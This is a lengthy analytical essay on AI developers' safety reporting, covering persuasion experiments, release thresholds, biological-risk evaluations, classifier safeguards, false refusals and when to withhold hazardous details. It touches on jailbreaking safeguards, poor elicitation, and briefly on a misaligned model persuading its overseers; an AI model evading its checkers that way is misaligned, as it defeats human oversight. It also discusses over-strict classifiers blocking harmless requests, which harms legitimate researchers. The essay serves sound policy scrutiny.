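Most developers publish much less than this. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the reporting from 0 to 3 in each of their seven categories. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with too little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outsiders.

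Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for outside papers on each subject and generally kept only peer-reviewed ones. A peer-reviewed paper about bias will almost always describe its bias test in detail, while a system card can cover many other subjects and leave bias out. The scores also measure how much detail a report contains, not how good the test was. But a developer average below 1 is very low, since one vague sentence was enough to score 1.

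Outsiders can test a public model for bias, but they can't find out how much the company paid its data labellers unless somebody tells them. Only 8% of developers' release reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

The researchers also interviewed ten people at developers, and some admitted that the omissions were partly deliberate. One said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject". Reports on hateful or sensitive content were more common, partly because companies worry about their reputations. Developers' average score for environmental reporting fell from above 2 in mid-2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, so they knew how to report more than they later did. Bias reporting also declined over the period, although it recovered in the last quarter, which included just 11 models.

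A company can report catastrophic risks well and social impacts poorly. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which DeepSeek failed, but Reuel and colleagues gave DeepSeek the higher score for social impact reporting, 0.77 to Anthropic's 0.51. DeepSeek's lead comes mainly from its scores on privacy and financial costs. Anthropic scored slightly higher on bias and sensitive content.

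The study excluded effects on trust, inequality and employment because it covered properties that developers can often assess without knowing how people will use the model. Even a perfect score would therefore leave out many important societal harms.

A follow-up, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 102,000 evaluation results of all kinds. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported comparable results, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. A single published score, whether from a developer or an outsider, may therefore be less certain than it looks.

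### How persuasive are current models?

The experimental evidence on persuasion is unusually strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the effect of a neutral chat about something else.

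The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, but the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily have been luck. In a later experiment, the AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

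The AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were bad at spotting false claims.

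If Heron's maker tested only short replies, it could report that Heron was no more persuasive than a good debater, then sell a product that writes long ones. The company should disclose the length of the replies, the instructions Heron received and the share of its claims that were false. It should also report results for different groups, because in these experiments the AI's advantage over people was larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

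The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by less than 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A company should publish both the immediate and the later results, because an effect that fades in months could still influence an election held the day after the conversation.

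The experiments may also exaggerate what the models could do outside a study. The participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation, and most voters won't spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger's chatbot. Changing someone's mind also isn't always harmful, especially if the arguments are true.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. The highest risk level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced five criteria for the risks it tracks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet the criteria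 and argued that many of its problems needed solutions across society, such as ways to trace where online content came from.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn. He said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Hackenburg and colleagues' results partly support him, since most of the effects faded and fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the results also show that a company can measure persuasion before release if it is willing to pay for thousands of conversations.

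The critics were more worried about future models. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change looked like a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Mowshowitz argued that harm from a sufficiently persuasive AI might be impossible to undo, because the people it had persuaded wouldn't want to undo it, and it could even convince them that it wasn't dangerously persuasive. No model in the experiments came close to this, but Mowshowitz argued that a company should track such a risk long before it becomes a problem.

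OpenAI had a reasonable case that persuasion didn't meet its five criteria. However, in the same framework it created "research categories" for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there, and promised to study the research categories further and share summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasion, but left it out of the research categories without a clear reason.

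Other organisations did the opposite. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed persuasion alongside biological and cyber risks. It put most of the 18 models it tested in a "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The Shanghai report shows that persuasion can be covered in the same report as weapons, but a warning that applies to most models does little to help readers choose between them.

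OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, as the EU's code requires, but doesn't define any risk levels for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence operations. But if monitoring is the main safeguard, the public needs to know how many operations the company detected, how many people they reached and how long they ran, not just the individual cases in misuse reports.

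### One report or two?

The best argument for a single report is that the company makes a single decision about whether to release Heron. If evidence about emotional reliance appears in a blog post three months later, executives can easily ignore it when they make that decision. Harms covered in a separate report may also get less attention and weaker promises, as persuasion did after OpenAI removed it from its main framework. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn she worried that companies would give risks lower priority just as their models got closer to posing them. The two kinds of harm can also overlap. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model with the wrong goals could persuade the people who check it.

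The reasons for a separate report are mostly practical. A company can test for biological risks before launch, but it needs months of use to measure emotional reliance. Studying societal harms also requires different experts, such as psychiatrists and sociologists. Thresholds based on deaths or financial damage don't suit harms like loneliness.

On balance, companies should publish rates from real use in a separate report, perhaps every six months, and include the latest rates in each new system card. In Heron's card, the company could report that an estimated 0.2% (range 0.1% to 0.4%) of its predecessor's weekly users showed signs of heavy emotional reliance, and that Heron did slightly worse than its predecessor on the same test conversations. The company could also commit to measuring the rate again 60 days after release and specify how large an increase would make it change the product.

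## How should a report get from test results to a release decision?

A company has to argue that its test scores support its release decision, because no score can settle whether it should release a model. A reader who accepts the decision to release Heron accepts four inferences.

| Step | What Heron's maker claims | Evidence a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| From scores to ability | Heron can explain why laboratory work failed | Refusals, elicitation, human baselines and ranges of uncertainty |
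| From ability to threat | This would help a novice make a pathogen | A threat model, reasons to think this ability holds attackers back, and ideally a trial with people |
| From threat and safeguards to residual risk | With the classifier on, a catastrophe is unlikely | Red-team results, gaps in coverage, security against theft, and an estimate of how many people would try |
| From residual risk to release | The benefits justify the remaining risk | Who benefits, what a delay or a restricted release would cost, and who decided |

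A mistake at any step can undo good work at the others. At the first step, a lower score doesn't always mean a weaker model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, compared with 0.81 for the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic looked at the answers and found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter ones and skipped small steps that earned marks, so it sensibly concluded that the model had not become less capable.

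The second step often depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. A company may argue that Heron can't pass on this skill, so its high scores on written questions don't matter much. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments relying on this barrier create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed without expert training, but it involved explosives rather than pathogens, and failed attempts rarely become case studies. A company that treats tacit knowledge as a barrier should therefore test how much of it an attacker would need.

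### What STREAM asks of the conclusion

The sixth group in STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, contains five criteria for how a company interprets its results. A company can meet them once for the whole report instead of separately for every test.

First, the report should state its overall conclusion and explain how the evidence supports it. If Heron does well on three biological tests and badly on a fourth, readers need to know which results the company relied on. A list of scores followed by "we judge the risk to be low" leaves them to guess.

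Second, the company should state what results would have proved its conclusion wrong and whether it decided this before testing. Heron's maker did this by setting its threshold at a gain of 20 points.

Third, it should predict how models will perform in the near future. Readers can use these predictions to prepare and to judge the company. If Heron's maker expects its next model to score 75% on laboratory troubleshooting and the model scores 90%, the company understands its progress less well than it thought, and readers should trust its safety margins less.

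Fourth, the report should disclose how long the company had to interpret the results before release. Two days may be enough to notice a high score, but it is hardly enough to find out what caused it.

Finally, the report should describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean. If two of the five virologists who advised Heron's maker thought the model had crossed the threshold, saying only "We concluded that it had not" would be true but very misleading. Staff might be less frank if they expected their objections to be published, but the company can report the objections without naming who raised them.

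### The 2025 critique

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that companies published strong test results and then declared their models safe without explaining why.

OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biological tests, and OpenAI noted that the remaining test was close to saturation. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but didn't explain how it knew that o3 could not yet do so. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key stages of an attack. It offered only scores from six multiple-choice tests and didn't say what would have changed its conclusion.

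Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly pointed out that the model was weaker than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so Sonnet 4 could be weaker and still be dangerous.

The cyber sections had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models didn't succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but it didn't say what success rate would be. Its Deep Research product had solved 70% of them. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten.

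Stein-Perlman also thought that companies were underestimating their models through poor elicitation. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from an older Claude model, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it recalculated it to allow several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman admitted that he had picked these examples because they were bad, and that nobody outside the companies could do a systematic study.

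One reader replied that very high thresholds might be reasonable because the tests, unlike real work, don't require a model to remember things for weeks or learn on the job. That may well be right, but Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies hadn't given their reasons, and they could have explained this one in a paragraph.

### Have the reports improved?

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 is much better on the main point, because it explains how the company interprets its results, as Stein-Perlman had asked companies to do. It lists the strongest evidence that the model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, then the limitations that persuaded Anthropic that it doesn't. It also gives numerical benchmarks for most of its automated tests and compares the model with 57 human participants on one of them.

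Anthropic still uses comparisons with stronger models, but the logic of one of them is now sound, as it wasn't for Sonnet 4. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, Anthropic argues that the model is below the threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic had already judged Mythos 5 to be below that threshold, so a weaker model should be too. The conclusion depends on whether that judgement about Mythos 5 was right.

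Companies have made less progress on saying which results would change their conclusions. OpenAI gave and justified thresholds for some tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but then had no threshold for the most realistic biological test of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the chemical and biological section of the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic doesn't specify a result that would have put the model over the threshold for novel weapons. The section also has no forecast for the next model, no record of how long the review took and no account of any disagreement. It clearly meets the first criterion in STREAM's sixth group, but little of the rest.

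### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic calls this threshold CB-2. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do everything from designing a weapon to deploying it without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic adds that "well-resourced" means something like having millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the "small number" of specialists could be hundreds.

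Anthropic considered an exercise in plant biology the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the capability threshold. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and the pairs had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the fungus or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

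This result is striking, but six pairs is a very small sample. Generalists would take the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, and somewhat less often if specialists kept a modest advantage. Those odds are too close for the result to show clearly whether Mythos 5 replaced all of the specialists' knowledge or only some of it. Anthropic also describes no pairs who worked without the model, so the 40 to 95 days are the graders' opinion rather than a measurement.

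Two other findings supported the same conclusion. Mythos 5 outperformed every other model Anthropic tested at predicting which modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly, and it was better at ignoring misleading data. Several of the experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

On the other side, Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses. Mythos 5 was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced a new idea that reviewers found convincing. It also showed poor judgement, carrying out plans in which it had identified flaws and underestimating how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic added that AI models usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests,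 and that it couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it. The company also wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and could materially improve their chances of making a novel weapon. Both can be true because CB-2 concerns replacing an expert, and a model can make a team much faster without replacing anyone.

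The argument is reasonable but has two weak points. First, CB-2 assumes a competent team with money and trained scientists, who could correct some of the model's bad plans themselves. Anthropic could answer that a world-leading specialist would bring the strategic judgement the model lacks. The second is harder to answer. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 may already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas", and if one of those areas is the main barrier for a particular weapon, the model has crossed the threshold for that weapon. Anthropic doesn't name the areas, probably for good reason, so readers can't tell whether this is the case.

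They also can't see the graders' scores for each team, or how many experts took part in the red-teaming. Most of the tests with people used an earlier version of the model without refusal training. Anthropic expected that version's abilities to be similar to the final model's, but didn't directly compare the two.

An outside review of the next model, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found some of the same problems. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't crossed CB-2, but noted that the judgement may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. They also suspected that the tests hadn't brought out the model's full ability. They estimated that human participants in a test of designing RNA sequences had received two to ten times the resources the model got. The Mythos 5 card partly supports this suspicion. When Anthropic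 gave that model more time, twice the tokens and reports from earlier attempts, it improved on nearly every measure of the same test, though the reports may have helped more than the extra time and tokens.

### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but it still had to estimate the residual risk. It rated the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty. It also admitted that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The "low" rating therefore depends partly on Anthropic's belief that such states aren't making this a priority, which few readers could check.

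A word like "low" is hard to dispute because readers can't tell what probabilities it covers. The August risk report was more specific, as Mowshowitz recounts. Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that any one threat actor would try to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance that a successful weapon would be used within a decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. With ten such actors, the total would be roughly between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range of estimates Anthropic discussed.

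The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and "low" seems a strange word for a 2% chance per decade of something worse than COVID-19. Mowshowitz thought several of the inputs were too small, especially the chance of an accidental release, but he could dispute them only because Anthropic had published them. A company that publishes such estimates should give each figure with and without its models, since a model like Mythos 5 might change the chance that an attempt succeeds.

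The June card included none of this. Anthropic released the model on 9 June and left the detailed discussion of residual risk for its next risk report, which came out 66 days later. If the company needed that analysis to decide on the release, it should have included a summary in the card.

### Changing the threshold as a model approaches it

In August, Constantin reported that Anthropic had rewritten the CB-2 threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The change came in version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 26 May, two weeks before Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card. Anthropic had probably seen at least some of the model's results by the time the new version took effect.

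The change seems to have decided the outcome. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced actors, which is very close to the old wording. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that the old text concerned "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. But the change probably altered the result for at least one model, which a clarification should not do.

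Anthropic (2026) says in its list of updates that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". This may be true, since almost any useful tool significantly helps a team of scientists, and the old wording could therefore have covered models that add little to the danger. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must be able to relax a rule when they have good evidence, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. He also considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help.

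Mowshowitz's stronger objection is about timing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company built its original policy on if-then commitments, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. Such a promise is valuable because the company makes it before it has a product waiting. If the company can redefine the threshold when a model gets close, the promise is weakest at the point where it is most needed. Mowshowitz would like companies to honour the old threshold even when they have come to think it is wrong, and to accept some real drawbacks in doing so.

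In this case, honouring the old wording might have required little extra from Anthropic. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of biological work and give policymakers recommendations on the most worrying threats. It had already done much of the first part for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, by adding classifiers that block advanced biology. Its recommendations for the whole industry at this level are more demanding and include much stronger security against theft, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them on its own.

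The simplest remedy is to judge the first model after a threshold changes under both the old and new wordings. Anthropic could have written that Mythos 5 probably crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and explained why the new one was better. Readers could then have disagreed with the change without suspecting Anthropic's motives.

### What "treated as High" means

OpenAI avoided a similar argument in July 2025 by acting without a definite answer. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse and run code, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it turned on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

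With this kind of statement, a company makes a promise about safeguards without claiming that the model has the dangerous ability, or even that it probably does. A headline that "OpenAI's new agent can help make bioweapons" would therefore be wrong, as would the claim that OpenAI had found that the agent couldn't. The label also doesn't show that the safeguards are good enough.

When the evidence is unclear, as with Astra's cyber rating, precaution is usually the right choice. It allows protections to be put in place before experts agree.

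But a company that has already accepted the stricter safeguards has less reason to find out what the model can do. Anthropic says that when it has the necessary protections in place, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. That is a fair way to save effort, but the model's ability still matters if someone steals the weights or gets past the classifier. A company that applies a precautionary label should publish the evidence on both sides, a rough estimate of how likely the model is to have the ability, and what would persuade the company to remove the label.

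### What to disclose about safeguards

Once a company stops arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous, its case for release depends on its safeguards. Readers need four kinds of evidence about those safeguards.

The company should first list the products, customers and staff that each safeguard applies to, and everyone who is exempt. When Fable 5's classifiers detect advanced biology in the Claude app, an older and weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal by default. Vetted users can apply for a version without these blocks. A report that mentioned only "classifiers" would omit these differences. Exemptions can matter a great deal, as they did when Anthropic's contractors had no biological classifiers for eleven months.

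The company should also report how well the safeguards resisted deliberate attack, including who the testers were, how many hours they spent, what they knew about the system, what counted as success, and whether the company has fixed what they found. "No universal jailbreak" means only that no single trick works on nearly every question, so an attacker who is stuck on one problem may still get the one answer they need. Results also depend on who the testers are. Mowshowitz noticed from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, so a company that relied on its own staff and a bug bounty might have been too confident.

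A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block such requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains why false refusals are hard to avoid, using the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A sophisticated attacker could present dangerous work as this kind of research.

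An overall rate of false refusals can hide a much higher rate in one subject. Suppose Heron's classifier blocks only 0.1% of all harmless conversations. If biology makes up 0.5% of those conversations and all the blocked ones are about biology, the classifier blocks one in five harmless biology conversations. Researchers will then complain or leave, and the company will be under pressure to relax the classifier. Constantin notes that Anthropic loosened the biological safeguards on one of its public models this year. A company that does so should add new test results to the card, because the old ones came from testing the stricter safeguards.

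Finally, the company should describe the gaps it knows about, or at least their number and seriousness if the details would help an attacker. Evidence from real use can help only a little here. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes only one misuse case involving Fable or Mythos-class models, in which somebody copied a model's abilities. But Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the period covered by the report ended.

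### How total risk can rise when every release looks acceptable

The marginal risk of each release can be small while total risk keeps growing, partly because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every new model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 5% relative to the models before it, an increase any company could call negligible. After ten releases the chance would be 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10), and after twenty it would be more than two and a half times as high.

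Total risk can rise even if new models are no more capable than the old ones. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and each has a 10% chance of leaving a serious hole in its safeguards this year. If the holes are independent, the chance that an attacker can find at least one is 41% (1 − 0.9^5), compared with 10% for a single company. The fifth company adds less than seven points to the total, and it can truthfully say that its model is no more capable than the other four.

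Anthropic gives a serious argument for considering marginal risk anyway. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. That could happen, but every developer thinks of itself as careful, so they could all use the argument to keep going.

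A marginal comparison should consider how severe a harm would be as well as how likely it is. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reassures readers partly by saying that it doesn't think a state is more likely to get hold of the unprotected model than of other models on the market. But Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, and if thieves are equally likely to steal two models, the more capable one is more dangerous.

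A fixed baseline solves part of the problem. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing a team that has the new model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Later releases can't raise that baseline, so ten small increases in capability would show up as one large increase. Heron's maker could report how novices with Heron performed compared with novices using tools from 2023 and novices using tools from last month. The comparison with last month's tools would show how much danger withholding Heron would prevent, while the comparison with 2023 would show how much the industry has added since then.

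## Which details should be withheld because they could help misuse?

Some of the details that would help readers check Heron's risk assessment would also help an attacker. The 200 laboratory questions with Heron's best answers would make a fairly good troubleshooting manual, and the phrasing that got past the classifier would work for anyone who copied it. But most of a report is harmless. Knowing that sixty novices took part in a trial, for example, doesn't help anyone grow a pathogen. The company has to separate the dangerous details from the harmless ones, and it has a selfish reason to withhold too much, because it can leave out details that make it look careless by saying they could help terrorists.

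### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes several ways information can be dangerous, three of which matter here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person may work out the details alone. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough, as with the nuclear bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public.

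Attention hazards are the easiest to overlook. Someone who wants to cause mass harm has many options, most of which wouldn't work well, and has to search for one that would. Experts who publish a ranking of the threats that worry them most do part of that search for the attacker, and a more accurate ranking helps more. So even if the facts about an obscure pathogen are in an old journal, that alone doesn't justify Heron's maker in naming it. Mentioning "biological weapons" doesn't create this hazard, because every would-be attacker has already heard of them.

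Hiding a detail clumsily can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. If Heron's maker listed ten pathogens and blacked out the name of one, readers would wonder about that one.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the information's benefits far outweigh its risks. He also points out that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. Some of that scepticism should apply to an AI company that decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish.

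### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

AI researchers had an early version of this argument in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI described the delay as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also borrowed from computer security, including two master's students at Brown University who replicated the model to show that an attacker could easily do the same. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers not to assume that lessons from software flaws would apply to AI.

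Publishing a detail makes little difference to attackers who would have worked it out or heard it from one another anyway, or to those who can't understand it or lack the equipment to use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the detail but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 1,000 people would like to make a pathogen and might read Heron's system card. If 900 couldn't use a certain detail and another 80 could find it elsewhere, publishing it helps the remaining 20.

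The size of this group depends on the detail. Almost anyone can use ready-made attack code or the phrasing that beats Heron's classifier, so publishing either helps many people with no skill. A subtle scientific insight is useless to most people, but it could help even a very capable team if only a handful of scientists in the world would have thought of it.

Heron's maker might also argue that a rival will publish the same detail next month. Shevlane and Dafoe think companies and researchers should ignore this argument and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If every company expects another to publish, they can all use this argument to justify publishing. The marginal risk argument for releasing a model has the same weakness.

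Disclosure helps defenders most when they didn't already know about the problem, a solution exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws generally meet all three conditions. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, and many computers install the fix automatically, which is why coordinated vulnerability disclosure normally ends with publication. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

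Publishing how to make a pathogen is even more dangerous. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV after decades of work, so instructions for a new virus might give defenders nothing they could use in time. Nobody can withdraw the instructions once they are published. Information that helps an attacker also may not be the kind that defenders need. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

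Some biological information, however, is more like a software flaw, because it reveals a weakness that somebody can fix. If Heron's maker discovers that a DNA supplier's screening misses certain orders, it should tell the supplier first and publish the general finding once the supplier has fixed the problem. The same biological test can reveal both repairable weaknesses like this one and knowledge that stays dangerous indefinitely, so it is useful to distinguish them.

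The case for withholding details varies among societal harms. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Detectors can help, but publishing one lets attackers practise against it. The team behind Grover, a program that generates fake news articles, found that articles its detector missed were harder to detect afterwards unless the detector was trained on many of them. Heron's maker could therefore keep the workings of its fake-account detector private while publishing how many accounts it found and how often it was wrong. Emotional reliance usually involves no attacker, so preventing misuse is rarely a reason to withhold how often it occurs.

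### Putting numbers on the choice

These factors suggest a rule. A company should publish a detail if:

expected benefit > (actors helped) × (rise in each one's chance of success) × (harm)

Suppose Heron's maker is deciding whether to publish exactly how it raised Heron's score from 12% to 71%. The numbers here are invented. Publishing the detail would raise the chance of a successful attack by two in a million for each of 20 actors, and a successful attack would kill 1,000,000 people. The expected number of deaths from publishing is 20 × 0.000002 × 1,000,000, or 40.

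The benefit of publishing comes from outside experts, who might notice that the company had underestimated its model. Suppose their scrutiny cuts the chance of a mistaken release from 1% to 0.9%, and each mistaken release kills 50,000 people on average. Publishing then saves an expected 0.001 × 50,000, or 50 lives, which is more than the 40 deaths it is expected to cause, so the company should publish. But each additional actor adds two expected deaths. With 25 actors, the expected deaths equal the expected lives saved, and with more than 25 the company should keep the detail private.

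The answer also changes if the company can get most of the scrutiny privately. Suppose it shows the detail to a government institute, whose experts cut the chance of a mistaken release to 0.92%. Publishing would then lower the chance only to 0.9%, which would save another 10 lives but lead to 40 deaths. This is the best argument for sharing some details only with trusted experts. The argument depends on those experts being good and on the company listening to them when nobody else is watching.

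Real inputs are far less certain than these. Nobody has a list of people who want to make a pathogen, and such people are unlikely to answer a survey. No experiment could measure a rise of two in a million, because researchers would need millions of attempted attacks to detect it. The number of deaths is also a guess, because successful attacks are so rare. If each of the three inputs to the harm estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the harm could be anywhere from 0.04 to 40,000 deaths. The benefit is just as hard to estimate, because nobody knows how often outside criticism stops a bad release.

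The rule is still useful when either the risk or the benefit of publishing a detail is close to zero. The number of people in a trial, the tools the comparison group had and the range of uncertainty around a score help honest readers a great deal and almost no attackers. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers but add little for readers, who mainly need to know that testers found one and how long it took. Most of the details that readers need to judge a test are of little use to attackers.

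In borderline cases, companies have good reason to lean towards caution, because they can publish withheld details later but can't take back what they have published. This argument is weaker for details that readers need before a model is released. If experts learn about a bad test a year late, the model may have been public the whole time.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sorts the information from a biological evaluation into 18 items and gives each a default audience. The first tier is for the public. The second is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, other developers, important suppliers and selected researchers. The third is for those directly responsible for preventing the harm, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency.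 The table shows how the tiers apply to Heron.

| Item | What Heron's maker would share | Default audience | Can the result change this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Whether Heron helps novices fix failed laboratory work | Public | No |
| Scientific domain | Biology, and perhaps virology | Public | Yes, for the sub-domain |
| High-level methods | That it used a question set and a trial with novices | Public | No |
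| Methods for public benchmarks | Everything | Public | No |
| Participant profile | The novices' training in biology and experience with AI | Public | Yes, for the level of detail |
| Models tested | Heron's name and version | Public | Yes |
| Task examples | A harmless or redacted question | Public | Yes |
| Analysis methodology | How it calculated the scores | Public | Yes |
| Key high-level findings | The main scores, and the risk level with and without safeguards | Public | Yes |
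| Results on public benchmarks | Everything | Public | No |
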